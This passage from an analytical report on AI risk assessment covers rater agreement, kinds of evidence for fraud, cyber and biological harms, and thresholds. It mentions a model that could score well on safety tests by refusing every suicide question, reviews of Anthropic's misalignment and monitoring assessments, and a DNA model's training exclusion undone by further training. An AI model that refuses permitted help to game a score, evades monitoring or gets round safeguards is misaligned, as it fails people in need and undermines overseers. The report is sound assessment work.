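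In interviews, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. The most lenient asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most whether the user would then seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by driving the user away. The strictest wanted attention to the user's culture and an explicit statement of the AI's limits. Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication would force one of them to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy, and that longer calibration might only produce conformity.

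However, the four checks suggest that the rubric caused some of the disagreement. One psychiatrist said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and may imagine different people. Raters who do so are interpreting the question differently, and a short description of the user would reduce that difference.

The anchors for the limits criterion have a gap too. A 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer *and* oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation to seek professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither score. The rubric should have had separate questions about the disclaimer and the recommendation. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on most of the answers and disagreed only about whether a chatbot must always say that it is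 an AI, which is a question of values.

The evidence for three coherent philosophies is also weaker than it looks. The printed anchors define a harm score of 5 as no foreseeable harm, so the strictest psychiatrist's high scores most likely mean that this person saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues interpret those scores the opposite way. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate an outlook from one person's habits. Separating them would require several psychiatrists with each outlook, to see whether those who share an outlook also give similar scores.

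If experts still disagree over values, averaging their scores is a poor way to settle the dispute. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a reply a 4 for stating limits, the strict one nearly always gave it a 2. The average is 3, which under the rubric describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before they start and that each score be labelled with it. A label such as "safety-first" is too vague to explain why an assessor gave a 4, so assessors should state the rule they applied to the disputed question. The organisation can then publish the result under each rule and say which rule it used for its decision. Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for caution, for instance by sending the disputed kinds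 of conversation to a human.

### Fault or finding

People who build safety tests for AI models are divided about low agreement between raters. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers. One, with more than ten years' experience, said reliability was necessary for validity but not sufficient, and wanted the field to work harder on reliability. Another, who builds mental-health benchmarks, had put expert raters through many group discussions and several rounds of scoring to reach acceptable agreement.

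A third developer saw low agreement as a finding. She pointed out that people in the West may worry about different stereotypes than people elsewhere, and she wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of views.

Five people recruited largely through professional contacts can't show how common either view is, but both can be right about different items. Better definitions will help if raters disagree because nobody defined "harm". But if a joke is insulting in one country and harmless in another, training raters to give one answer removes information that the benchmark's users need.

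Some benchmark developers avoid the choice by dropping disputed cases. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels, often by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases. Excluding these cases raises reported agreement but leaves a benchmark of easy cases. A risk panel that did the same could lose the items that most needed its attention.

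### Withholding the certificate

*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a different response for robots in healthcare. Under this scheme, a robot earns a certificate for a particular task, such as moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, by reaching a required level on each critical ability. If assessors can't score an ability reliably, the robot gets no certificate for it, and the operator must instead put controls in place, such as human supervision.

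The scheme measures agreement between assessors with weighted kappa, or with Krippendorff's alpha if there are three or more. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.70 for most abilities and 0.80 for those critical to safety or dignity. In the wheelchair example, two assessors score how well the robot preserves the patient's dignity and reach a kappa of 0.58, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.75. The lower end is below 0.80, so the certificate does not cover dignity. The operator has to write a dignity policy, set standards for staff, supervise every transfer and provide a way to report concerns. Eide and Holt introduce the agreement figures with the word "suppose" but later attribute them to a pilot study, so they are best treated as an illustration.

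Using the lower end of the interval guards well against a lucky result in a small sample, but it makes the test very strict. In another part of the example, assessors judge 30 staged scenes of patient distress. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, Bland's formula implies that two assessors would just pass if they differed on one scene and fail if they differed on two. None of the psychiatrists' criteria would come close to passing.

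That strictness is reasonable when the fallback is a nurse standing beside the robot, but it has drawbacks. A manufacturer whose robot handles patients roughly might prefer that nobody could score dignity reliably, because the robot would no longer have to pass that part of the test. The supervising nurse also has to judge dignity, which the assessors couldn't agree on, although the nurse can ask the patient.

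Eide and Holt, whose company develops governance tools, also go straight from a low kappa to the controls. It would be better to run the four checks first, since adding a missing anchor takes less effort than a lifetime of supervision. If the disagreement remains, their idea applies well to AI risk. When a panel cannot agree on whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, the developer can restrict the model to vetted customers, which limits the harm if the pessimists are right.

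### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Assessors who agree may have missed the same thing. The two RoB 2 reviewers used software that by default displayed the three paragraphs it ranked most relevant to each question. In a test on other trials, the top three included the passage that human reviewers had marked as evidence in only 45.5% of cases. Reviewers could add paragraphs, and another passage sometimes contained the same information. But across 276 trials, reviewers kept the language model's answer to 57.6% of the questions, and whenever two reviewers keep the same wrong answer, kappa goes up.

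Disagreement alerts a panel to a possible error, but there is none when every assessor makes the same mistake, so someone has to check for shared blind spots. The coordinator can do this by slipping in a practice case with a known flaw, or by asking one assessor to search for evidence without the software.

Assessors can also agree because the rubric covers something easy to judge instead of something important. For example, two people will nearly always agree on whether a chatbot refused a request. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, a model could do well on such a test by refusing every question about suicide, and so fail people in a crisis. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A rubric should likewise pair each easily counted item with one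 that would reveal if a company had maximised the count at the expense of what matters.

Assessors sometimes answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The psychiatrists scored how severe any harm would be and how likely it was, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.914. Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists relied on a general impression of risk. They may have, but the rubric also gives a harmless reply a 5 on both criteria by definition, which raises the correlation. A fairer test would calculate the correlation only for replies that someone considered harmful.

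Companies can learn the rubric too. One of the benchmark developers thought that any measure becomes unreliable with enough use. Another said that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because models will soon be trained on it, and he gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. A rubric for companies can't be kept secret, since they need to know what evidence to provide.

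If the rubric measures disclosure, a company that writes its documents to fit is doing what the rubric's author wanted. But the score is misleading when readers take it as a measure of safety. A company can easily add "we will halt development if safeguards are inadequate" to its policy, and every assessor will correctly record that the sentence is there. A better rubric would also ask for evidence that is hard to produce unless the company follows its policy, such as a dated record of a decision made under it, or interviews with the staff who would have to carry it out.

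Keeping the score from before a revision also helps. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk reports, expected Anthropic to make changes to one such report and had already taken those changes into account. METR (2026) published both its original review and its updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought of the report before the changes.

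### One verdict, two reasons

Agreement can be misleading when assessors reach the same verdict for different reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, assesses the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October. On a rubric with one item for overall risk, the two scores would match even though the reasons differed.

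Their reasons do not match, as the separate parts of the argument show:

| Item | Anthropic | Jurkovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability is the main reason the risk is low |
| Alignment | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | The report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
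| Safeguards | They would probably prevent catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment | Monitoring seems weaker than the public evidence suggests |
| Overall risk | Low | Low, as a best guess |

The reason the risk is low matters for the next model. If good alignment and safeguards keep it low, a more capable model might also be safe. But if it is low mainly because the models can't do much damage, there is less reason to expect it to stay low as they improve.

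A rubric can reveal the reasons behind assessors' verdicts only if they score capability, alignment and safeguards before giving an overall judgement. Assessors should also record which of these their verdict depends on, which they can work out by imagining that each one failed in turn and checking whether they would still call the risk low. They should record their confidence separately, because a best guess of "low" and a well-supported "low" justify different amounts of caution.

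METR found a similar split in the same report's section on the risk that AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company sets such a threshold so that it can act while the risk is still low. A rubric therefore needs separate items for the size of the risk and for whether the model has crossed the threshold.

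The two reviews were also based on different evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their review relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. For the November review, METR had extensive non-public data as well. The rubric should record what each assessor saw and who could block or edit the result. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can see how much of the judgement they could check themselves.

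An organisation that knows what a verdict depends on also knows when to reopen it. A "low" risk verdict that depends on a model's limited capability should lapse when the company trains a more capable model.

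## When domains offer different kinds of evidence

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes several incidents, including one in January 2024 in which criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Victims report such frauds, banks trace the money and journalists write about them, so assessors can reasonably require documented cases before rating the evidence "clear". If they also required documented cases of catastrophic biological attacks, they would have to rate that evidence "absent" until an attack happened.

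### Counting incidents

Suppose a rubric scores evidence as "absent" for no recorded incidents, "partial" for one to nine and "clear" for ten or more. Fraud and abusive images will always score "clear", and the rarest harms will always score "absent", however grave they are. An organisation that ranks its domains by these scores will put the risk of a pandemic last.

Records of rare harms are usually empty. For example, a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a ten-year record (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

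For common harms, counts are also less informative than they look. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards for 2024, 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The monitor collects media reports, which software sorts and groups, so its totals also depend on what journalists cover and how the collection methods change. The report therefore warns against treating the increase as a rise in actual harm.

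A long list of AI-assisted crimes doesn't show how much AI contributed, because some of the criminals would have succeeded without it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI-assisted scams and intimate images made without consent as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. They also say that recorded cyberattacks may have increased because defenders now detect more of them.

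### What each kind of evidence can show

Besides incident records, an evidence file may include controlled trials, benchmarks, red-teaming results (from deliberate attempts to misuse or break a system) and expert argument.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Easiest to get for | Hardest to get for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | The harm happens | How often it happens, and whether it would have happened without AI | Fraud, intimate images | Biological attack, loss of control over AI |
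| Controlled trials of people with and without AI | How much AI improves performance on a task | Whether the gain carries over to real attackers and newer models | Computer-based tasks | Whole attacks; harms with no human attacker |
| Benchmarks | What a model knows or can do on set problems | Whether a person could turn that into harm | Hacking, scientific knowledge | Physical work, slow social harms |
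| Red-teaming | At least one way to cause the harm exists | How many people could find it; what a better team would find | Chatbots, practice computer networks | Tools whose output someone would have to test in a laboratory |
| Expert argument | How a harm could come about, and what it depends on | Whether the premises are true | Any domain | None, though it is hard to check for harms without precedent |

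Controlled trials measure marginal risk most directly, because they compare people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several in biology, and their results differ widely. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though those with a model got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with internet access alone.

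These findings are compatible, since a chatbot can more easily help with analysis on a screen than with manual skill at a laboratory bench. But if a rubric's only criterion were "a controlled trial showing improvement", experts would give credit for the second study and none for the first. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly. They want future studies to separately measure finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

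Trials are also slow. By late 2026 the models in the laboratory trial were well out of date, so its result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a current model. According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, such trials understate the risk anyway, because hands-on skill matters less than most researchers assume.

Developers can run a benchmark as soon as they finish a model, but the result is less direct evidence of harm. On a virology troubleshooting test, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. Chan and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model could help anyone complete a whole experiment. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 hacking contest for school pupils but solved nothing in a professional-level one. An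 assessor who saw only the school contest result would have greatly overestimated the system's abilities.

A red team that succeeds provides stronger evidence than one that fails. The World Internet Conference reports that frontier models, given explicit instructions and network access, have carried out multi-step attacks on their own on practice networks without active defences. This shows that such attacks are possible, but not that they would work against a company with active defences. When a red team finds nothing, the system may be safe, or the team may have had too little time.

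For some harms, such as losing control of an AI system far more capable than today's, the main evidence available is expert argument. This argument is most useful when it connects other evidence. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines several sources to estimate how particular future capabilities would change the risk. Assessors can then dispute one step of the argument at a time.

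### No evidence of risk, and evidence of no risk

"No evidence of added risk" can describe a question nobody has studied, a weak study that found nothing or a strong study that found nothing. Only the strong study is much evidence that the risk is low. A simple ratio shows the difference:

strength of evidence = chance of this result if AI adds risk / chance of this result if AI adds none

A ratio well above 1 is evidence that AI adds risk, a ratio well below 1 is evidence against this, and a ratio near 1 is almost no evidence either way.

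The empty ten-year record is again a useful example. If the annual chance of catastrophe is 0.5% without AI and 1% with it, the chance of an empty record is about 95% without AI and 90% with it. The ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the record is almost worthless as evidence of whether AI raises the risk, even though AI doubles the annual risk in this example.

If AI made no difference, a trial using the usual 5% threshold would find no significant difference 95% of the time. If AI did help, a large trial with an 80% chance of detecting the gain would miss it 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a non-significant result is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. A small trial with a 20% chance of detecting the gain would miss it 80% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Both trials would appear in a summary as "no significant effect", but only the large one is a good reason to worry less.

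The same caution applies to early biological studies that found no significant advantage from language models, such as OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 people and a RAND exercise in planning attacks. Before treating either as reassurance, an assessor should find out the smallest benefit the study could have detected.

A single scale from "absent" to "clear" can't distinguish evidence that AI adds little risk from a lack of evidence. Experts should therefore rate the same file twice, once for evidence that AI adds risk and once for evidence that it adds little. For the second rating, "partial" could require a trial with at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain that matters, and "clear" could require such trials with current models for each important group of possible attackers. If a domain scores "absent" on both ratings, its risk is unknown, and the organisation should not report it as safe.

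Several AI companies have acted on this distinction. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had no incidents to count when they assessed AI-enabled biological tools. These are specialised models that, for example, design proteins or predict a pathogen's properties. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method in six steps: define categories, search for tools, shortlist them, survey the landscape, assess each tool and calculate a composite score.

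The search covered eight categories. It found 890 tools in the literature, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through targeted searching. These add up to 1,131, although Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. The researchers identified 367 of these tools as possibly being at the frontier of capability, then chose 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

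They assessed each of the 57 on two dimensions. One was its misuse-relevant capability, and the other was its maturity and availability, meaning how developed the tool is and how easily people can get it. The composite score put each tool in one of three bands:

| Band | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action ("Red") | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action ("Amber") | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

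A tool can reach the top band even if no one has misused it, which is necessary when assessing a rare and grave harm. The lowest band is also well named, since "no immediate action required" does not mean that a tool is safe. The 23% applies only to the 57 tools assessed, which the researchers selected from those most likely to be at the frontier, so it does not measure the share of all biological AI tools that are dangerous.

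The composite also hides how much of a tool's score comes from its capability and how much from its accessibility. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capability and how accessible it was, and that eight of the 13 tools in the top band (61.5%) were fully open source. A government needs both scores because it would respond differently to a capable tool that anyone can download than to an equally capable one that its developer controls. Averaging the two would also be a mistake because a harmless tool does not become dangerous by being easy to get.

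Zakaria's presentation does not define the levels on either dimension, or give the number of people who scored each tool or how often they agreed. The boundary between Amber and Red matters most, because RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes Red as high concern and Amber as needing case-by-case follow-up. An agreement rate for that boundary would show how many of the 28 tools in these two bands a second team might have put in the other band.

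### Reading about tools or testing them

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had argued for assessing AI-enabled biological tools from published literature and conversations with experts. Smith, Rose and colleagues give practical reasons in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. The tools do such different jobs that a test for one is often meaningless for another, and using them well takes specialised skill, so assessors can read about far more tools than they can test. Choosing which tools to test is also hard. A few large companies build the leading chatbots, but researchers across universities and industry build biological tools, and some of the best need little computing power, so the usual warning signs don't apply.

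Testing can itself be dangerous, because showing that a tool can complete a step towards a weapon also produces information about how to complete it. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that testers can ask a chatbot to reproduce existing knowledge, whereas testing a biological tool may mean creating new knowledge about weapons, which is more dangerous. It too recommends that governments start with regular assessments based on the literature.

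The main objection is that assessors can only read what someone has written. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods. Scientists who build a protein design tool normally publish how well it does its intended job and have little reason to measure how it could be misused.

Chan and colleagues discuss Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, and an assessor reading their work could reasonably have credited this as a safeguard. Another team later tested the model and found that further training could partly get around the exclusion. Without that test, an assessor could not have learned of this weakness from the literature.

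Scoring tools one by one may also miss capabilities that they have only in combination. In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that this could happen when a general AI system is used with a biological tool. Zakaria makes a similar point about tools that developers connect to AI agents.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Smith and colleagues accept that testing may be warranted when reading identifies a high-risk group of tools but can't establish how dangerous they are, and the index recommends urgent testing of its priority tools. Reading first is sensible with more than a thousand tools to cover, but it means nobody will test the tools that score low. An organisation could test a small random sample of these low-scoring tools on harmless tasks that need the same abilities, to find out how often the literature misses something.

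### Whether mixed evidence lowers agreement

A file that combines trials, benchmarks and arguments might also be harder to score consistently. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where reviewers often have to weigh randomised trials together with observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to patients without assigning their treatment.

Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013), in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, found that experienced reviewers can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence, especially when it is complex. The details are in their longer report, *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (2012). Twenty-two reviewers independently completed ten exercises about drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. They scored the evidence on four criteria and then gave an overall grade for its strength. All ten exercises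 included randomised trials, and six also included observational studies. Berkman and colleagues measured agreement with AC1, Gwet's alternative to kappa:

| Criterion | What the reviewer judges | Trials | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Whether flaws in the studies could distort the result | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | Whether the studies point the same way | 0.51 | 0.40 |
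| Directness | Whether they measure what the question asks about | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Precision | How narrowly they pin down the effect | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Reviewers agreed less about observational studies than about trials on three of the four criteria, but the difference was statistically significant only for risk of bias. The design of the exercise partly explains even that difference. Reviewers received a quality rating for each study, and every trial was rated "fair". This made it easy to give all the trials similar scores, and AC1, the measure of agreement, rises when most scores are the same. For the observational studies, reviewers were not told the criteria behind the ratings.

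Removing the mixed evidence made almost no difference to agreement on the overall grade. AC1 was 0.20 across all ten exercises and 0.22 across the four with trials alone. Agreement on the four criteria did not predict agreement on the grade. Much of the disagreement probably arose because the reviewers' organisations were free to combine the criteria in their own ways. A fixed rule for combining them might therefore improve agreement on mixed evidence more than removing the studies that aren't trials. Agreement was substantial in the one exercise where a meta-analysis had already combined the trials into a single result.

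Studies of GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, differ on how consistently raters apply it. *A system for rating the stability and strength of medical evidence* describes an early pilot in which 17 experienced reviewers rated 46 outcomes and all agreed on only three, with a median kappa of 0.09. Unanimity is hard to reach among 17 people, but the kappa is also very low. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) reports more favourable results for raters who had first completed two training exercises.

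The studies also differ on which criterion is hardest to judge. Agreement on precision was low among Berkman's reviewers and lower still in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, where two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.18 on precision and 0.84 on consistency. Yet *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* reports that precision is among the most consistently judged criteria and that directness needs the most judgement. Reviewers can apparently agree on a criterion in one body of evidence and disagree on it in another, so an organisation should pilot its rubric in every domain it covers.

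GRADE also shows how a single standard can be unfair. It starts evidence from observational studies at "low", and raters may then upgrade it for reasons such as a very large effect. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence* notes that users have reported difficulties with social and public health measures in particular. Researchers can randomise patients to a pill far more easily than citizens to a smoking ban, so evidence about the ban starts with a lower rating for reasons unrelated to whether the ban works.

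### Common questions, separate modules

The main remedy is to use common questions, such as the six from Kapoor and colleagues, and write a domain module for each harm under them. The sample below covers the question about marginal risk. It has a cut-off of 30 November 2026, and its evidence file contains only a few documents for each domain.

| | Fraud by impersonation | Intrusion into computer networks | Biological misuse |
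|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Fraud by email, telephone or human impersonators | Attackers with ordinary hacking tools | Similar people with the internet but no AI |
| Minimum evidence ("partial") | A documented fraud in which AI imitated a real person | A documented intrusion in which the attacker used AI | A controlled trial in which AI significantly improved performance on a relevant task |
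| Full credit ("clear") | The minimum, plus a confirmed loss in which AI replaced accomplices the fraudster would have needed | The minimum, plus evidence that AI did most of the attacker's work | The minimum, plus a significant gain in physical laboratory work or across a whole series of steps |
| Does not count | Totals of media reports | Contest scores; a rise in recorded attacks | Benchmark scores alone; the absence of past attacks |
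| Evidence in the file | The Arup fraud | An intrusion reported in November 2025, with 80–90% of the effort automated | A 4.16-fold gain on computer-based tasks; no significant gain in the laboratory trial |
| Score | Clear | Clear | Partial |
| Score if only real cases counted | Clear | Clear | Absent |
| Evidence that AI adds little | None | None | The laboratory trial, if it was large enough to detect a gain that matters |

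The intrusion score is the easiest to challenge because Bengio and colleagues attribute the figure of 80–90% to an AI developer whose models the attacker had used. A stricter module that required independent confirmation would lower the score to "partial".

These documents can't show that a trial result and a confirmed fraud deserve the same level. Specialists in each domain should draft its module, because they know what traces a real risk would leave and which tests people can run safely. But the body that will act on the scores should make the final decision about which kinds of evidence are equivalent, because a group that sets its own standard can make its domain look more or less alarming than the others. That body should let specialists from every domain comment on all the modules, then decide before scoring starts and publish its reasons.

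For each kind of evidence, that body can estimate the ratio described earlier, which is how much more likely the evidence is if AI adds risk than if it doesn't. Two kinds of evidence belong at the same level if their ratios are similar. These estimates will be rough, but specialists can argue about them in the same terms whether they study bank fraud or viruses.

The severity of a harm should not affect the evidence level. If biological misuse were rated "clear" on thinner evidence because the stakes are high, "clear" would mean different things in different domains. It is better to keep the levels equally demanding and let the organisation act sooner in some domains, for example by requiring safeguards at "partial" for irreversible harms and at "clear" for the rest. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences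 could be widespread and hard to reverse.

### Evidence that few people may see

Some of the best evidence on the gravest harms is too hazardous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information from a biological safety test into three tiers:

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, who took part, the main findings and the study's limitations |
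| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed analysis |
| Only those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model, private test data |

The tier can change with the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, so that outsiders can check the claim. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the details private. Both policies are reasonable, but together they give the public detailed reports of reassuring results and brief reports of alarming ones. An assessor who marks down brief reports will then score the evidence of risk lowest for the most dangerous models.

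Secrecy also limits who can find a mistake. The Global Risk Index does not name its 57 tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, had to assemble a substitute list from a public database to compare the index with the laws that cover such tools in the United States and Britain. Their list contained 42 American and 11 British protein engineering models, and they acknowledge that it omits some influential ones. They think the names in the index were withheld deliberately to avoid helping attackers, and they withheld the names in their own list too. Nobody outside the index project can use a substitute list like this to check the index's scores.

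RAND is building a successor that will update continuously. It will publish summaries and share the more detailed assessments only with trusted government audiences. Government scientists could then challenge a score, though most academics still could not.

A rubric should therefore record beside each score who was able to check it. At least two people with access should independently score the restricted items, because agreement among assessors who saw only the public file doesn't show how reliably others judged those items. The organisation can still show a tool's developer the reasons for a Red rating, since the developer already knows most of what the tool can do.

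## When harms share no scale and each domain has its own experts

Two harms can have equally strong evidence but differ in severity. An organisation that has scored the evidence on fraud, pathogens and intimate images still has to decide which deserves attention first. It measures these harms in different terms, such as money, deaths and lost dignity, and it may also have to weigh them against losing control of an AI system. The experts who score one domain have often never scored another, so an apparent difference between domains may only reflect how each panel scores.

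### Four ways to compare unlike harms

Here are three invented cases. An attack on a payment system costs £2 billion and kills nobody. A released pathogen kills 150 people and costs £300 million. A website makes sexual images of 20,000 people without their consent, costing £20 million in legal fees and lost work.

The most direct method is to convert every harm to one unit, usually money. Governments use a value of statistical life, which is roughly what they will spend to prevent one expected death. At £2 million per death, the pathogen does £600 million of harm and ranks well below the payment attack. At £15 million per death, it does £2.55 billion and ranks first. It overtakes the payment attack at about £11.3 million per death. The images rank last if the organisation values each victim's loss of dignity at £1,000, but above the payment attack at £100,000.

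More research on the three cases would not settle the value placed on each harm. Conversion at least makes these values explicit, so a reader who disagrees with one can substitute another. Conversion also helps an organisation divide its budget. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that fixed limits on risk allow a consistent allocation of safety resources, though they note that risk estimates alone could do the same. If the organisation multiplies harm by probability, it makes a further value judgement, because it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths as no worse than 1,000 certain deaths.

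Parallel scales avoid putting an explicit price on harms by giving each kind its own scale. The designers match the scales level by level, for instance by putting 200 deaths at the same level as £1 billion. This matching requires value judgements: to add a dignity scale, the designers would have to decide how many victims of intimate image abuse belong at the same level as 200 deaths. Loss of control over AI has nothing to count, so its levels could describe how hard recovery would be, from a system that its operators can shut down within hours to one that nobody can stop.

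A panel can also rank whole cases by deliberation, or use discussion to place them on parallel scales. In Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants discuss each hazard and then vote on the order of magnitude of its severity in each impact category. Deliberation can take account of harms that no scale covers, but the result depends on who is on the panel and how the cases are described to them. A panel without anyone who understands what victims of intimate image abuse go through may well rank that harm too low.

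The last option is a profile that lists deaths, costs and victims side by side without a total. Whoever acts on the profile then has to weigh these harms against each other. This is the most honest option when experts disagree about how much weight each harm should get, but it isn't neutral, because a harm the profile leaves out is easy to forget.

### Dollars, casualties and speed

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, looked for common minimum thresholds at which AI companies should strengthen their safeguards. They wanted to make companies comparable within each domain, and they ended up with a different measure for each:

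| Domain | Measure | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Expected harm per year, in dollars | A model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network |
| Biological misuse | Expected casualties | None yet |
| Automated AI research | Speed of AI progress | At least five times the usual speed for at least three months |

For cyberattacks, they estimate the harm from each kind of attack with a simple product:

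expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of these would succeed, costing another $12 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through the company's servers. That figure doubles if anyone can download the model and falls to $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access.

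Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. They acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to a published estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They make only one strong claim, that the total for public access would exceed $1 billion anywhere in that range. Even this comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small incidents.

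The proposed threshold does not use the dollar figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, while earlier models never did. Anterola and colleagues say that this change would justify the threshold even if the dollar estimates were wrong. But the threshold conflicts with their dollar estimates, under which a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mainly through phishing and other common crimes. That is about 50 times their reference figure, yet the model would not cross the threshold.

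They also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to keep a single lucky success from crossing the threshold. This has no effect, because with their method one success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%. For the requirement to work, the minimum would need to be higher, such as 5%.

For biological misuse, researchers measure harm in casualties to avoid a disputed conversion into dollars. Risk is still the frequency of attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the harm each success causes. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their recorded frequency is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Researchers can use breach reports to correct a bad estimate of cyberattacks, but they have no comparable records for biological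 attacks.

Experts could estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack, but Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise that did this for every stage, used an explicit baseline and was accepted across companies. Existing tests don't fill this gap, because models score near the maximum on some tests of planning knowledge and no standard test covers a whole attack. Anthropic's own trials come closest. In those trials, people's written protocols improved by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. However, the samples were small, the company gave no confidence intervals, and outsiders can't repeat the trials.

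They suggest that a future biological threshold should count only gains at the stages that need physical work or hands-on skill, because gains in planning leave the overall chance of success unchanged. That reasoning is wrong if the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, since doubling any one of them doubles the whole. A better reason is that some stages have more room to improve. A 50% success rate can at most double, while a 1% rate could rise a hundredfold.

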